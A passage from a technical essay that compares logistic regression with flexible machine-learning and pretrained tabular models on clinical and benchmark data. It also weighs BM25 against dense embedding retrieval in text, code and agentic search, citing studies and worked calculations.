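These ceilings can be low. Suppose a hospital's records divide its patients into two equally large groups, one with a 10% risk of readmission and one with a 30% risk. Even a method that assigns every patient the correct risk will predict "no readmission" for everyone, since that is the more likely outcome in both groups. It will be right 80% of the time, the same as a method that ignores the records and always predicts "no readmission".

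The AUC of this perfect method is only 0.66. Three quarters of the readmitted patients come from the high-risk group, but so do 44% of the others. If we pair a random readmitted patient with a random other patient, the method ranks the readmitted one higher in 42% of pairs and ties in 47%. Counting each tie as half gives 0.66. No model could do better with those records, though a researcher who saw that score might try a larger one.

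More informative records could make more accurate predictions possible. *Machine-learning-based prediction models for high-need high-cost patients* (2020) compared several methods with and without data on healthcare costs.

| Method | AUC, clinical data only | AUC, clinical data and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.708 | 0.824 |
| Random forest | 0.738 | 0.837 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.716 | 0.844 |
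| Deep neural network | 0.716 | 0.842 |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Changing the method raised the score by at most 0.03, while adding costs as a predictor raised every score by 0.10 to 0.13. Logistic regression with only age, gender and costs scored 0.821, well above the best score any method reached without costs.

If a simple method has reached the noise ceiling, no future method can beat it on the same inputs. This prediction is much stronger than the one that follows from an unfair comparison, so it needs stronger evidence than a few tied scores.

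### The flat maximum effect

Another advantage of logistic regression on tables is that its exact weights often hardly matter. If we plot the accuracy of a weighted sum against its weights, the peak is usually broad and flat. Statisticians call this the flat maximum effect.

Take two predictors, x₁ and x₂, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of ρ = 0.5. One score weights them 2:1 and the other 1:1.

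A = 2x₁ + x₂, with variance 5 + 4ρ = 7

B = x₁ + x₂, with variance 2 + 2ρ = 3

covariance of A and B = 3 + 3ρ = 4.5

correlation of A and B = 4.5 / √(7 × 3) = 0.98

Doubling one of the weights barely changes the order in which the score ranks people, and the loss in accuracy is equally small. If A is the best weighted sum for predicting some outcome, its errors are uncorrelated with both predictors, so B's correlation with the outcome is exactly 0.98 times A's. For example, if A's correlation is 0.50, B's is 0.49.

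The effect is weaker when the predictors have less in common. A and B correlate at 0.95 when the predictors are uncorrelated and at 0.87 when ρ = −0.5. The weights also need the right signs, since x₁ − x₂ correlates with A at only 0.19 in the original example.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made a practical case for equal weights in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979). One of his examples used ten measures to predict the grades of 90 graduate students. Human judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. Regression weights reached 0.57 when tested on students not used to fit them, and equal weights did slightly better, at 0.60. Ninety students are too few to estimate ten weights well, so errors in the regression weights reduced accuracy more than fitting improved it. In another example, with 861 psychiatric patients, regression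 reached 0.46 and equal weights only 0.34.

David Hand extended the argument from the choice of weights to the choice of method in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006). On ten standard datasets, he compared the best published result with linear discriminant analysis, an older relative of logistic regression that also separates classes with flat boundaries. The linear method achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common class. Hand argued that simple models capture the large regularities and leave only small gains for later models.

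A small calculation shows how quickly such gains can shrink. If d predictors each correlate at r with the outcome and at ρ with one another, the best weighted sum explains this share of the outcome's variance:

R² = d r² / (1 + (d − 1)ρ)

When r and ρ are both 0.5, one predictor explains 25% of the variance, two explain 33%, three 38% and four 40%. Adding more predictors never raises the total above 50%.

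Hand's percentages have the same weakness as the shares Ellington and colleagues computed for their automatically built baselines. On one of his datasets, the linear method achieved 91% of the possible improvement, yet its error was 8.3% and the best method's was 1.4%. The flat maximum effect shows only that many weighted sums are about equally good. Depending on the data, a rule with curves or combinations of predictors could still be much better than all of them.

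### Seventy-one clinical studies

Medical researchers have often tried such rules. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that used both logistic regression and machine learning to predict a yes-or-no outcome for patients. The machine learning methods were mostly decision trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, which can draw curved boundaries.

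The studies contained 282 comparisons of AUC. Christodoulou and colleagues rated a comparison as having a low risk of bias only if it passed five checks. The validation had to be sound and clearly described, and both methods had to start from the same predictors, with the same preliminary selection among them, the same treatment of continuous variables such as age, and the same corrections for rare outcomes. They rated a comparison as high risk if any check was failed or unclear.

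They measured differences in logit(AUC), which is log(AUC / (1 − AUC)), because a gain of 0.02 in AUC is harder to achieve near 1 than near 0.5. The last column below converts their average differences back to AUC for a case where logistic regression scores 0.75.

| Risk of bias | Comparisons | Advantage of machine learning in logit(AUC), with 95% interval | Machine learning's AUC if logistic regression scores 0.75 |
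|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |
| High | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |

Machine learning clearly outperformed logistic regression only in comparisons that may have been biased. The most common problem was validation. In 48 of the 71 studies, the researchers described it unclearly or did it in a way that could favour one method, for example by tuning on all the data, including data from the test patients.

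The low-risk result is consistent with a noise ceiling, but it has other possible explanations. The median study had 1,250 patients and 8 events per predictor, where an event is a patient with the rarer of the two outcomes. That may be too little data to learn a curve or a combination of predictors, even if one exists. The methods were also modest by current standards, since 22 of the 26 studies with neural networks used a single hidden layer. The researchers could have done more with logistic regression too, since only seven of the 71 studies checked whether any predictor had a curved relationship with the outcome.

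### Clinical reviews and studies since 2025

The more recent reviews described here each cover a single condition, and their results differ. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025) examines models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even after surgeons reopen the blocked artery. Regression models had an average AUC of 0.83, with scores from 0.78 to 0.87. Machine learning models averaged 0.81, with scores from 0.65 to 0.98, and the reviewers attribute this wider spread to small samples and overfitting.

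Machine learning scored higher than regression in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* (2026), which covers leaks after surgery for stomach cancer. In its subgroup analysis of externally validated models, meaning those tested on patients from outside the original data, the pooled AUC was 0.85 for machine learning and 0.78 for regression. But the analysis included only two machine learning studies and four regression studies, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

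*Prediction models for progression and outcomes in degenerative cervical myelopathy* (2026) reviews models for patients with compression of the spinal cord in the neck. Machine learning models reached AUCs of up to 0.93, while a logistic regression with three predictors scored 0.74 to 0.77. But the regression had passed external validation, which none of the machine learning models had undergone. One of the machine learning models used 1,032 measurements from medical images and had about 0.08 events per predictor.

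The three newer reviews all compare averages from different studies, so some of the gaps may come from differences between patients. Christodoulou and colleagues avoided this by comparing methods within each study, and none of the newer reviews replaces theirs.

A comparison within one study can still be too small to be useful. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.881 for logistic regression and 0.885 for XGBoost, a popular program for gradient-boosted trees. With 78 patients, the study was likely to detect only differences of about 0.031 or more. The paper rightly warns that finding no difference is not evidence that the methods are equally good.

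Hospital readmission in Australia is a better candidate for a low ceiling on prediction. *Performance of Machine Learning Models in Predicting 30-Day General Medicine Readmissions* (2025) compared models that predicted which general medicine patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Logistic regression scored 0.62, a random forest 0.60 and XGBoost 0.55. In an earlier study of older heart failure patients, XGBoost reached 0.80 using detailed laboratory results, medication records and measures of physical activity. The two studies had different patients as well as different inputs, so richer records may not explain the whole difference.

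### The Fragile Families challenge

One response to weak rivals is to let everyone compete, as Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues did in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They used a study that had followed American families from a child's birth. Teams of researchers received nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, collected up to age 9. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether it had faced eviction. The teams had to predict these outcomes for the other families, and 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

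The organisers scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for a method that predicts the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries reached only about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

The organisers also fitted a benchmark, a linear or logistic regression with four variables. Three described the mother (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was an earlier measurement of the outcome or of something close to it. The best of the 160 entries were only slightly better than this benchmark. The size of the errors depended much more on which family the teams were predicting than on which method they used, and different methods mostly failed on the same families.

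We would expect this pattern near a noise ceiling. With so many teams, it is also much less likely that they all missed an easy improvement. But all the teams trained on the same 2,100 or so families, with about six times as many variables as families, and too little training data could make them all fail in the same places. The challenge shows that no method tried predicted well from those data. A much larger study with the same variables might still allow better predictions.

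### Linear models on the benchmarks

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. For most models, including the linear one, they tried 200 random settings in addition to the default. They also tested ensembles, which average the predictions from several settings.

They ranked the results by Elo rating, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means an expected 10 wins for every loss. They set the scale so that a random forest with default settings scores 1,000.

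| Model | Elo | Average improvability |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (a neural network), tuned and ensembled | 1569 | 6.4% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1000 | 21.0% |
| Linear model, tuned and ensembled | 919 | 30.6% |
| Linear model, tuned | 882 | 31.4% |
| Nearest neighbours, tuned and ensembled | 684 | 45.3% |

A lead of 650 points means RealMLP should beat the best linear entry on about 98% of datasets. Improvability is the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the given method's, so it depends on the size of the lead as well as on which method wins. The linear model didn't come first on any dataset. It got the same number of tuning trials as most of its rivals, so unfair tuning can't explain this result.

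*Beyond IID* (2026) introduced a broader benchmark, BeyondArena, with 142 datasets ranging from about a hundred to a million training rows. The three linear entries ranked 23rd, 26th and 27th out of 27, but together they came first on about six datasets. The three random forest entries together came first on about two, although two of them ranked higher overall than the linear ones. A linear model is therefore the best choice on a few of these tables, even though it does badly on most.

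### Models trained on invented tables

Tabular foundation models now lead these benchmarks. Most methods train from scratch on each new table, but a tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on a huge number of other tables, many of them artificial. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program generates these artificial tables. The program creates a random network of variables, in which each variable depends on earlier ones through a randomly chosen function. It then picks some variables as columns and one as the label. The neural network receives some rows with their labels and learns to predict the missing labels of the others.

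After this training, the weights stay fixed, even when the model is used on a new table. It takes the table's labelled and unlabelled rows together as input and predicts the missing labels. This helps most on small tables, where a method trained from scratch has too few examples to learn complicated patterns reliably. In *Beyond IID*, these models were strongest on tables of up to 10,000 rows.

In September 2026, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* reported first place on both TabArena and BeyondArena. The model's best version beat a tuned RealMLP on 96% of TabArena's test splits and 79% of BeyondArena's. Every method in TabArena's top ten was either a tabular foundation model or a system that automatically tunes and combines many models.

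Prior Labs has a commercial interest in these results. Researchers can download the basic model for free, but production use requires a paid licence, and the company does not disclose how its most accurate version works. Several of the benchmarks' creators also work there. A report from a rival company makes the general picture more credible. Cheng and colleagues have their own model to promote, and at the end of October they placed it 11th of 99 on TabArena and 10th of 41 on BeyondArena. TabPFN-3.5 was among the models ahead of theirs on BeyondArena's regression tasks, where the label is a number.

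By Prior Labs' own account, tuned ensembles of conventional neural networks still lead on three kinds of data. The first is tables with more than 100,000 rows. The others are grouped data, where the test rows come from, say, hospitals that are absent from the training rows, and temporal data, where the test rows are later than the training rows. On smaller tables, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best rivals on both grouped and temporal data. (On some grouped datasets, Prior Labs let its model see which group each row belonged to, whereas the benchmark's usual procedure removes that column.)

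Dataset size probably explains most of the weakness on temporal data. In *Beyond IID*, 57% of the temporal datasets had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others, and once the analysis controlled for size, temporal order had no detectable effect. The pretrained models of that time still struggled with grouped data, where the best of them ranked about six places lower. These exceptions don't favor the linear model, because the methods that do best there are also complex.

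### How both records can be right

One reason is that the benchmarks contain many tables whose inputs predict the outcome much better. TabArena includes datasets for predicting the strength of concrete from its ingredients, the noise of an aerofoil from its shape and the airflow, and the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. Physical laws closely link these outcomes to the inputs, often through curved relationships that a weighted sum can't fit. Prior Labs found that the leading models have AUCs above 0.997 on two other TabArena datasets. The AUC for the Australian hospital patients was only 0.62.

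The benchmark scores can also make small differences look large. An Elo rating depends on which method wins, not by how much, so a method that always scored 0.001 below the others would rank last. Improvability exaggerates small differences when scores are high. If one method has an AUC of 0.997 and the best has 0.998, their errors are 0.003 and 0.002, so the improvability is 33%. The linear model's average of 31% can therefore include both serious failures and differences too small to matter to a doctor.

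Sample size matters too. Half of TabArena's datasets have about 6,500 rows or more, about five times the clinical studies' median of 1,250 patients. The extra rows let a flexible method learn real patterns that are hard to detect in smaller samples. Pretraining may reduce this need for data, so the clinical results from 2016 and 2017 are poor evidence about how logistic regression would compare with today's pretrained models. The noise ceiling would still apply to those models, but the older methods may not have reached it.

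The two records also come from different selections of data. Erickson and colleagues excluded tables with fewer than 500 training rows and tables whose columns can't predict the label. Their rule against datasets on which several models tie exactly for first place could also have removed tables where every method already performs as well as possible, but it removed none. The clinical review by Christodoulou and colleagues instead excluded studies that used images, signals or very large numbers of measurements, which might have contained more patterns for complex methods to learn.

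Finally, the benchmarks leave each table's columns largely unchanged. A statistician who knows the subject might add the square of age or the product of two measurements, which could let the linear model fit a curve. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that such work could change their ranking. It would probably help the linear model most, because flexible methods can find many of these patterns without it.

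These differences explain how the two records can coexist, but they aren't enough to predict which method will win on a new table. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) looked for properties of TabArena's 51 datasets that predict which family of models does best. They tried hundreds, from the number of rows to measures of how much the columns overlap, and none reliably separated the datasets where neural networks do better from those where trees do. Only one property was reliably associated with the advantage of pretrained models over the rest, and it didn't help to predict the winner on datasets left out of the analysis. They did not study linear models, and 51 datasets may be too few, but the result is a reason to test methods on the table in question.

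### Telling a noise ceiling from a weak method

When logistic regression ties with a more complex method, the columns may contain no more information that would improve predictions. The training set may also be too small for the complex method to find that information, or the test set too small to show the difference. Two experiments that keep the columns and the test set fixed can separate these cases.

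The first is to train logistic regression and several flexible methods on increasing amounts of data, such as 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 rows. The second tests whether the comparison could detect a missed pattern. The researcher keeps the real columns but replaces the labels with artificial ones that depend on a known combination of two columns, with about as much noise as the real labels seem to have. A flexible method should beat logistic regression on these labels if the dataset is large enough.

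| Real labels | Artificial labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible method wins | Not needed | Logistic regression is too weak |
| Tie, and more rows no longer help | Flexible method wins | Both are near the noise ceiling |
| Tie, but the flexible method is still improving | Either result | Too few training rows |
| Tie, and more rows no longer help | Tie | The comparison can't detect a missed pattern |

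Adding a new column is another way to check whether the existing columns limit performance. If every method improves by a similar amount, as happened when researchers added healthcare costs, the old columns were the main limit, though not necessarily the only one. On the clinical data alone, the random forest's lead of 0.03 suggests that logistic regression had not quite reached the best performance those data allowed.

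With a very large dataset, Cover and Hart's inequality gives a direct estimate. Solved for the lowest possible error R*, with R₁ as the error rate of the single-neighbour rule, it becomes

R* ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2R₁)) / 2

An R₁ of 32% means that every method must err at least 20% of the time. If logistic regression errs 20.5% of the time, another method can lower the error by at most half a percentage point. With limited data, though, R₁ is usually higher than the value it approaches as the data grows, which makes the unavoidable error look larger than it is.

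These tests work for any fixed set of inputs, including the activations that a linear probe uses, but how informative a tie is depends on the strength of the best competing model. A clinical team that found in 2017 that logistic regression tied with a single decision tree and a small neural network should repeat the comparison with a pretrained tabular model.

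## When the data change: BM25 in text search

The comparisons so far have mostly tested methods on the same kind of data they were trained on, but search systems often have to work on different kinds. A company may train a retriever on questions people typed into a web search engine, and its customers may then use it to search medical records, contracts or source code.

BM25 has little to lose in such a move because it has learned almost nothing. People tune only two constants, k₁ and b, and the idf weights come from counting words in whatever collection the system is searching. A dense retriever computes its embeddings with millions or billions of weights, all fitted to training examples. On familiar text those weights let it match synonyms, but on unfamiliar text they may reflect similarities that no longer matter. (A linear probe has no such protection, since its weights all come from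 labelled examples.)

The two methods also tend to fail on different queries. BM25 misses documents that express the same idea in other words, while a dense retriever can miss an exact name or number. A system that uses both can beat either one, so BM25 can be worth keeping even where it is less accurate than the dense retriever.

### BEIR and the embedding models since

In 2021 Thakur, Reimers and colleagues published BEIR, a benchmark that tests search methods on datasets from many fields without first training them on those datasets. Neural methods had already overtaken BM25 on data that resembled their training data. But they often did worse than BM25 on BEIR, as Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) recount in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*. Learned sparse methods, which give a weight to each word in a vocabulary, and multi-vector methods, which store a separate embedding for every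 token, did better than ordinary dense retrieval.

That result no longer describes the best embedding models. The usual measure on BEIR is nDCG@10, which adds up 1 / log₂(rank + 1) for each relevant document in the top ten and divides by the highest total possible. If there is only one relevant document, ranking it first scores 1, second 0.63 and seventh 0.33. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) lists BEIR averages from 0.55 to 0.63 for six embedding models from 2024 and 2025. BM25 averages a little over 0.4.

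Some of that lead may come from familiarity with the benchmark. Weller and colleagues note that researchers have often accused embedding models of overfitting to BEIR. A high BEIR score is now weak evidence of how well a model will do on data it has never seen. The 2026 comparisons described here use newer tests, but each covers only one kind of material, such as web pages, source code or company documents. Qwen3 Embedding, which scored highest of the six on BEIR, appears in several of them and beats BM25 in some but not others.

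### Why one embedding cannot represent every combination

More training may not remove every weakness of dense retrieval, because a single embedding has a fixed size. Suppose each query has k relevant documents in a collection of n. An ideal retriever could rank any set of k documents first, given the right query. The number of such sets, C(n, k), grows quickly with n. For example, 46 documents contain 1,035 pairs. Weller and colleagues proved a lower limit on the number of entries, or dimensions, that embeddings need to make every such set retrievable.

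Let v₁ … v_n be the document embeddings and u_S the embedding of a query whose relevant documents form the set S. All are unit vectors in d dimensions. The proof requires every document in S to score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it, where γ > 0. Without a margin, small errors in the embeddings could change the ranking.

Take two different sets, S and T. Some document i is in S but not in T, and some document j is in T but not in S. The two queries must rank i and j in opposite orders:

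u_S · (vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 2γ

u_T · (vⱼ − vᵢ) ≥ 2γ

Adding the two lines gives

(u_S − u_T) · (vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ

Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, and a dot product can't exceed the product of its vectors' lengths, so the queries u_S and u_T must be at least 2γ apart.

Now draw a ball of radius γ around every query vector. None of these balls overlap, and all of them fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d, so there is room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d of the small balls. Each possible set of documents needs its own ball, which means that

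C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the embeddings need at least 12 dimensions when each query has two relevant documents, 425 when each has 100, and 3,296 when each has 1,000. Web search systems mostly use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096.

This limit applies to representing every combination, but real users ask for only a tiny fraction of them. It also depends on the margin, since with no margin and unlimited numerical precision, about 2k dimensions are enough for a collection of any size.

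However, finding suitable embeddings is harder than the formula suggests. Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the correct answers, without using a language model. With two relevant documents per query and about 100 documents in total, they needed more than 18 dimensions, although the formula requires only four. A real embedding model has a harder task because it must compute each vector from text without seeing the answers.

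### LIMIT, a test with very simple questions

To test the idea on real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that an invented person likes, and each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing. Every query has two people as its correct answers, and together the queries cover nearly every possible pair from a group of 46 people. A small version of the dataset contains only the documents for those 46 people.

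The table gives recall, the share of the correct documents that appear among the top results.

| Method | Vectors | Full version, top 100 | Small version, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | one entry per word | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| Promptriever | 4,096 dimensions | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 dimensions | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 dimensions | 4.8% | 19.0% |

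BM25 avoids the problem of size because its vectors have one dimension for each word in the collection. But the theorem alone can't explain why the embedding models did so badly. The models had thousands of dimensions, while the theorem requires only three for the small version, and adjusting the vectors directly succeeded with 12.

Unfamiliar data doesn't seem to be the main cause either. After Weller and colleagues trained one embedding model on about 2,000 similar examples, its recall in the top ten on the full version rose from almost nothing to only 2.8%. These models must have some other weakness in how they turn a list of facts into one vector, but the experiments don't identify it.

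LIMIT also suits BM25 unusually well, because each query repeats the exact words of the right documents. The researchers used BM25's failures to find and remove overlapping items from their list of things to like. When they replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score on the small version of LIMIT fell by more than 89%, to below the scores of most embedding models, while Qwen3 Embedding's score fell by 39%.

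### Searching source code

Queries about software contain both exact names and loose descriptions, so neither method has the kind of built-in advantage that LIMIT gives. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well the two methods find the files a programmer needs to edit. (Grep is a standard program for finding exact text in files.) Their main set has 1,265 descriptions of past changes to ten Python projects. Some are curated bug reports from an established benchmark, and the rest are the raw text programmers wrote when they submitted a change. A file counts as relevant if the change edited it, unless it contains only tests.

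One change to the pandas library shows how much the wording matters. The raw title contained "DOC" and "docs", so BM25 favored documentation files and ranked the right file eighth, while the dense retriever ranked it first. After a language model rewrote the description in terms closer to the code, BM25 ranked the file first and the dense retriever ranked it seventh.

Dense retrievers cut off long inputs, so researchers usually split files into chunks before computing embeddings. They often give BM25 the same chunks in comparisons, although it does better with whole files. On the curated queries, dense retrieval led BM25 by 0.121 in nDCG@10 when both used 1,000-character chunks. When BM25 indexed whole files, the lead fell to 0.034, which is within chance variation. Weak baselines like this also misled research on neural ranking before 2020.

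The researchers then had a language model read each query and add likely function names, file names and error terms before the BM25 search. The model did not see the correct files.

| Queries | Dense retrieval | BM25, whole files | BM25 with added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | 0.532 | 0.498 | 0.613 |
| Raw, 2022 | 0.572 | 0.447 | 0.635 |
| Raw, 2023 | 0.544 | 0.455 | 0.603 |
| Raw, 2026 | 0.597 | 0.539 | 0.651 |

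Without the added terms, dense retrieval led BM25 by 0.059 to 0.125 on the raw queries. With them, BM25 scored higher than dense retrieval on every set, though its lead was clearly larger than chance only on the curated queries. The same terms raised the dense retriever's score by only 0.03 to 0.07. Using ordinary search phrases instead of code terms didn't close the gap, so BM25 seems to have needed the particular words that the code uses.

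The result also depends on which files count as correct answers. The dense retriever was much more likely than BM25 to rank a test file first. If edited test files also count as relevant, its lead over whole-file BM25 on the curated queries grows from 0.034 to 0.165. Someone who wants to find tests as well as code could reasonably count them, and would then have a good reason to prefer dense retrieval.

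These results only partly support the idea that learned methods do worse when the data change. The raw queries from 2026 are newer than the embedding models' training data, yet dense retrieval did no worse on them than on older queries. Only the queries were new, however, because the code it searched was older. In a separate experiment on 36 projects, dense retrieval's lead was about 0.09 larger on raw descriptions than on rewritten versions of them, although raw wording might be expected to confuse a learned method.

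### Combining the two rankings

BM25 beat dense retrieval outright on 24% of the curated queries and 21% of the raw ones from 2026. A system that always picked the better of the two for each query would score about 0.09 higher than dense retrieval alone. Xue and colleagues tried to predict the better method from the query using several classifiers and two language models, but none reliably beat guessing.

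A system can avoid having to choose by merging the two lists. Reciprocal rank fusion gives each document a score based only on its rank in each list:

score = 1 / (c + rank in the BM25 list) + 1 / (c + rank in the dense list)

The constant c is usually 60. A document in third place on both lists then scores 2/63 = 0.0317, slightly more than one in first place on one list and eighth on the other, which scores 1/61 + 1/68 = 0.0311. Using ranks avoids comparing BM25 scores with cosine similarities, which are on different scales.

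Xue and colleagues chose this method using 604 queries, then tested it once on 539 held-out queries from other projects.

| Method | Development queries | Held-back queries |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, whole files | 0.507 | 0.432 |
| Dense retrieval | 0.550 | 0.533 |
| BM25 and dense retrieval combined | 0.609 | 0.551 |
| BM25 with added terms | 0.625 | 0.534 |
| BM25 with added terms and dense retrieval combined | 0.638 | 0.578 |

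The held-back scores count edited test files as relevant, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. In both columns, the combination scores higher than each of its parts, though its gain over dense retrieval on the held-back queries is small: 0.018 without the added terms and 0.045 with them. A more elaborate system that picked the best option for each query improved on the plain combination by only 0.005.

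BM25 can be less accurate than dense retrieval on average and still improve a search that combines the two, as long as it finds some relevant documents that dense retrieval misses. This makes BM25 harder to replace than if its use depended on being more accurate, because a better embedding model would have to fix the particular failures that BM25 corrects.

### When language models write the queries

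Language models trained to use web search write queries full of keywords and quoted phrases. One agent looking for a football match searched for `"61,880" football attendance`. Many neural retrievers were trained on natural-language questions, so these queries are a distribution shift for them.

Meng and colleagues tested several retrievers with an agent built on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They used BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark Hsu and colleagues used to test their search agent, Pi-Serini. The retrievers searched whole web pages in one version of the test and passages of at most 250 words in the other.

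| Retriever | Correct answers, passages | Correct answers, whole pages |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, default settings | 57.2% | 25.9% |
| BM25, k₁ = 10 and b = 1 | not tested | 50.6% |
| ColBERTv2 (one vector per token) | 52.1% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | 41.7% | 42.1% |

BM25 was the best of the five retrievers in the study when searching passages. With a second agent, built on GLM-4.7-Flash, it was slightly behind ColBERTv2 and a learned sparse method but still well ahead of Qwen3 Embedding.

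To check whether query style was responsible, Meng and colleagues had a language model turn the first agent's queries into natural questions, using the agent's notes on what it was looking for. Accuracy with Qwen3 Embedding rose from 41.7% to 45.9%, while accuracy with BM25 fell from 57.2% to 55.7%. This narrowed the gap from 15.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so the mismatch in style explains some of BM25's lead on passages, but less than half.

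The column for whole pages is a warning against calling BM25 immune to changes in the data. With the same agent, questions and default constants, accuracy fell by more than half because the texts were longer. Retuning the two constants recovered most of the loss. BM25 needs far less adjustment than a neural network in a new setting, but it still needs some. (Meng and colleagues chose the constants using the test questions, so 50.6% is probably a little optimistic.)

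Such details also help explain how Pi-Serini reached 74.6% accuracy with BM25, up from an earlier agent's 58.3% and about level with the 73.0% for dense retrieval. Retuning the constants alone added 18 points on a sample of 100 questions. The model also got longer lists of results and three tools. One runs a search and shows excerpts from the top five results, another pages further down the same list, and the third opens a document.

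Hsu and colleagues measured the effect of the longer lists separately, using GPT-5.4. When they increased the number of results per search from 5 to 1,000, the share of needed documents that appeared anywhere in the lists rose from 70.5% to 95.8%. The share whose text the model saw rose much less, from 70.5% to at most 74.7%, so a longer list is only partly useful if the model rarely looks beyond the top results.

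### Larger collections

A retriever that works on a small collection may fail on a large one, where many more documents look relevant. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, tested this with 500 questions about the records of a fictional company. They started with 1,144 documents, including all those needed for the answers, and added others in 27 steps until they had 511,959. The original documents also included some meant to mislead, which covered the right topic but gave, for example, the wrong date or an outdated decision.

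They compared BM25 and dense retrieval with an agent that could list folders, open documents and search for exact text, but had no ranked search. All three used the same language model to write the answers. The scores, out of 100, combine correctness and completeness.

| Documents | BM25 | File-exploring agent | Dense retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 77.4 | 58.1 |
| 21,614 | 64.9 | 62.6 | 44.2 |
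| 131,876 | 55.2 | 50.9 | 36.0 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 30.7 | 29.9 |

The agent did best on the smallest collections but fell behind as the files became too numerous to explore. On the full collection, it used up its 80 permitted model calls on 31% of the questions. The researchers then gave the agent BM25 in place of its file tools and tested it on 150 of the questions. Its score on the full collection rose from 36.9 to 69.4, compared with 54.8 for BM25 without an agent. The agent also read about a ninth as much text as before.

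The low score for dense retrieval is less informative. The embedding model had only 0.6 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of the largest Qwen3 version. The traps also favour exact matching, since they are similar in meaning to the right documents but differ in details. Rewording the questions reduced this advantage but did not remove it. On about 150 reworded questions with the smallest collection, BM25 scored 63.9 and dense retrieval 51.8.

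Some real documents pose the same difficulty. *Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) tested retrieval methods on 51 questions about a 780-page government financial report, which is mostly tables with thousands of similar figures. An agent that directly searched the text answered 58.8% correctly, while dense retrieval reached 35.3% at its best settings. BM25's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the agent's.

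Exploring files without a ranked search also worked well on BrowseComp-Plus until the collection grew. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 only ordinary file tools, and it answered 80.0% of the questions, against 69.0% when it used Qwen3 Embedding. When they enlarged the collection from 100,000 to 400,000 documents, accuracy on a sample of 100 questions dropped to 37.5% because the agent struggled to find a useful document to start from.

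### How a stronger model makes up for simple search

Before a search, a language model can add words that the BM25 query lacks, as in the experiment with code terms. If the search fails, the model can also try a synonym or a name it found in another document.

Repeated attempts shrink the difference between a good retriever and a mediocre one. Suppose a needed document appears in the results of a BM25 search 30% of the time and in those of a dense search 50% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of finding it at least once in m searches would be

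1 − (1 − p)^m

where p is the chance on each search. After ten searches this is 97% for BM25 and 99.9% for dense retrieval, so a gap of 20 points has shrunk to about three. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that misunderstands the question may make the same mistake ten times. The gap will then close more slowly, and some documents will stay out of reach.

The model also has to recognise and use what the search finds. In Pi-Serini's tests, BM25 returned about 94% of the needed documents somewhere in its results for both Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and GPT-5.5, but Haiku answered only 54.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 83.1% for GPT-5.5. Haiku ran more than twice as many searches per question but opened or cited only 41% of the needed documents, while GPT-5.5 opened or cited 59%. Hsu and colleagues also observed that GPT-5.5 tended to drop a wrong guess and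 return to the original clues, while Claude Opus 4.7 often kept searching for evidence about the same guess.

Careful reading can even compensate for finding fewer documents. In a 100-question test by Li and colleagues, the small model GPT-5.4 nano found 57% of the key documents with Qwen3 Embedding and only 28% with file tools. Yet it answered 73% of the questions correctly with file tools, 45% with Qwen3 Embedding and 32% with BM25. The file tools let it pick out the relevant lines, check exact details and follow them up. BM25's low score is probably due in part to the benchmark's standard setup, which uses the default constants, and these work badly on long pages.

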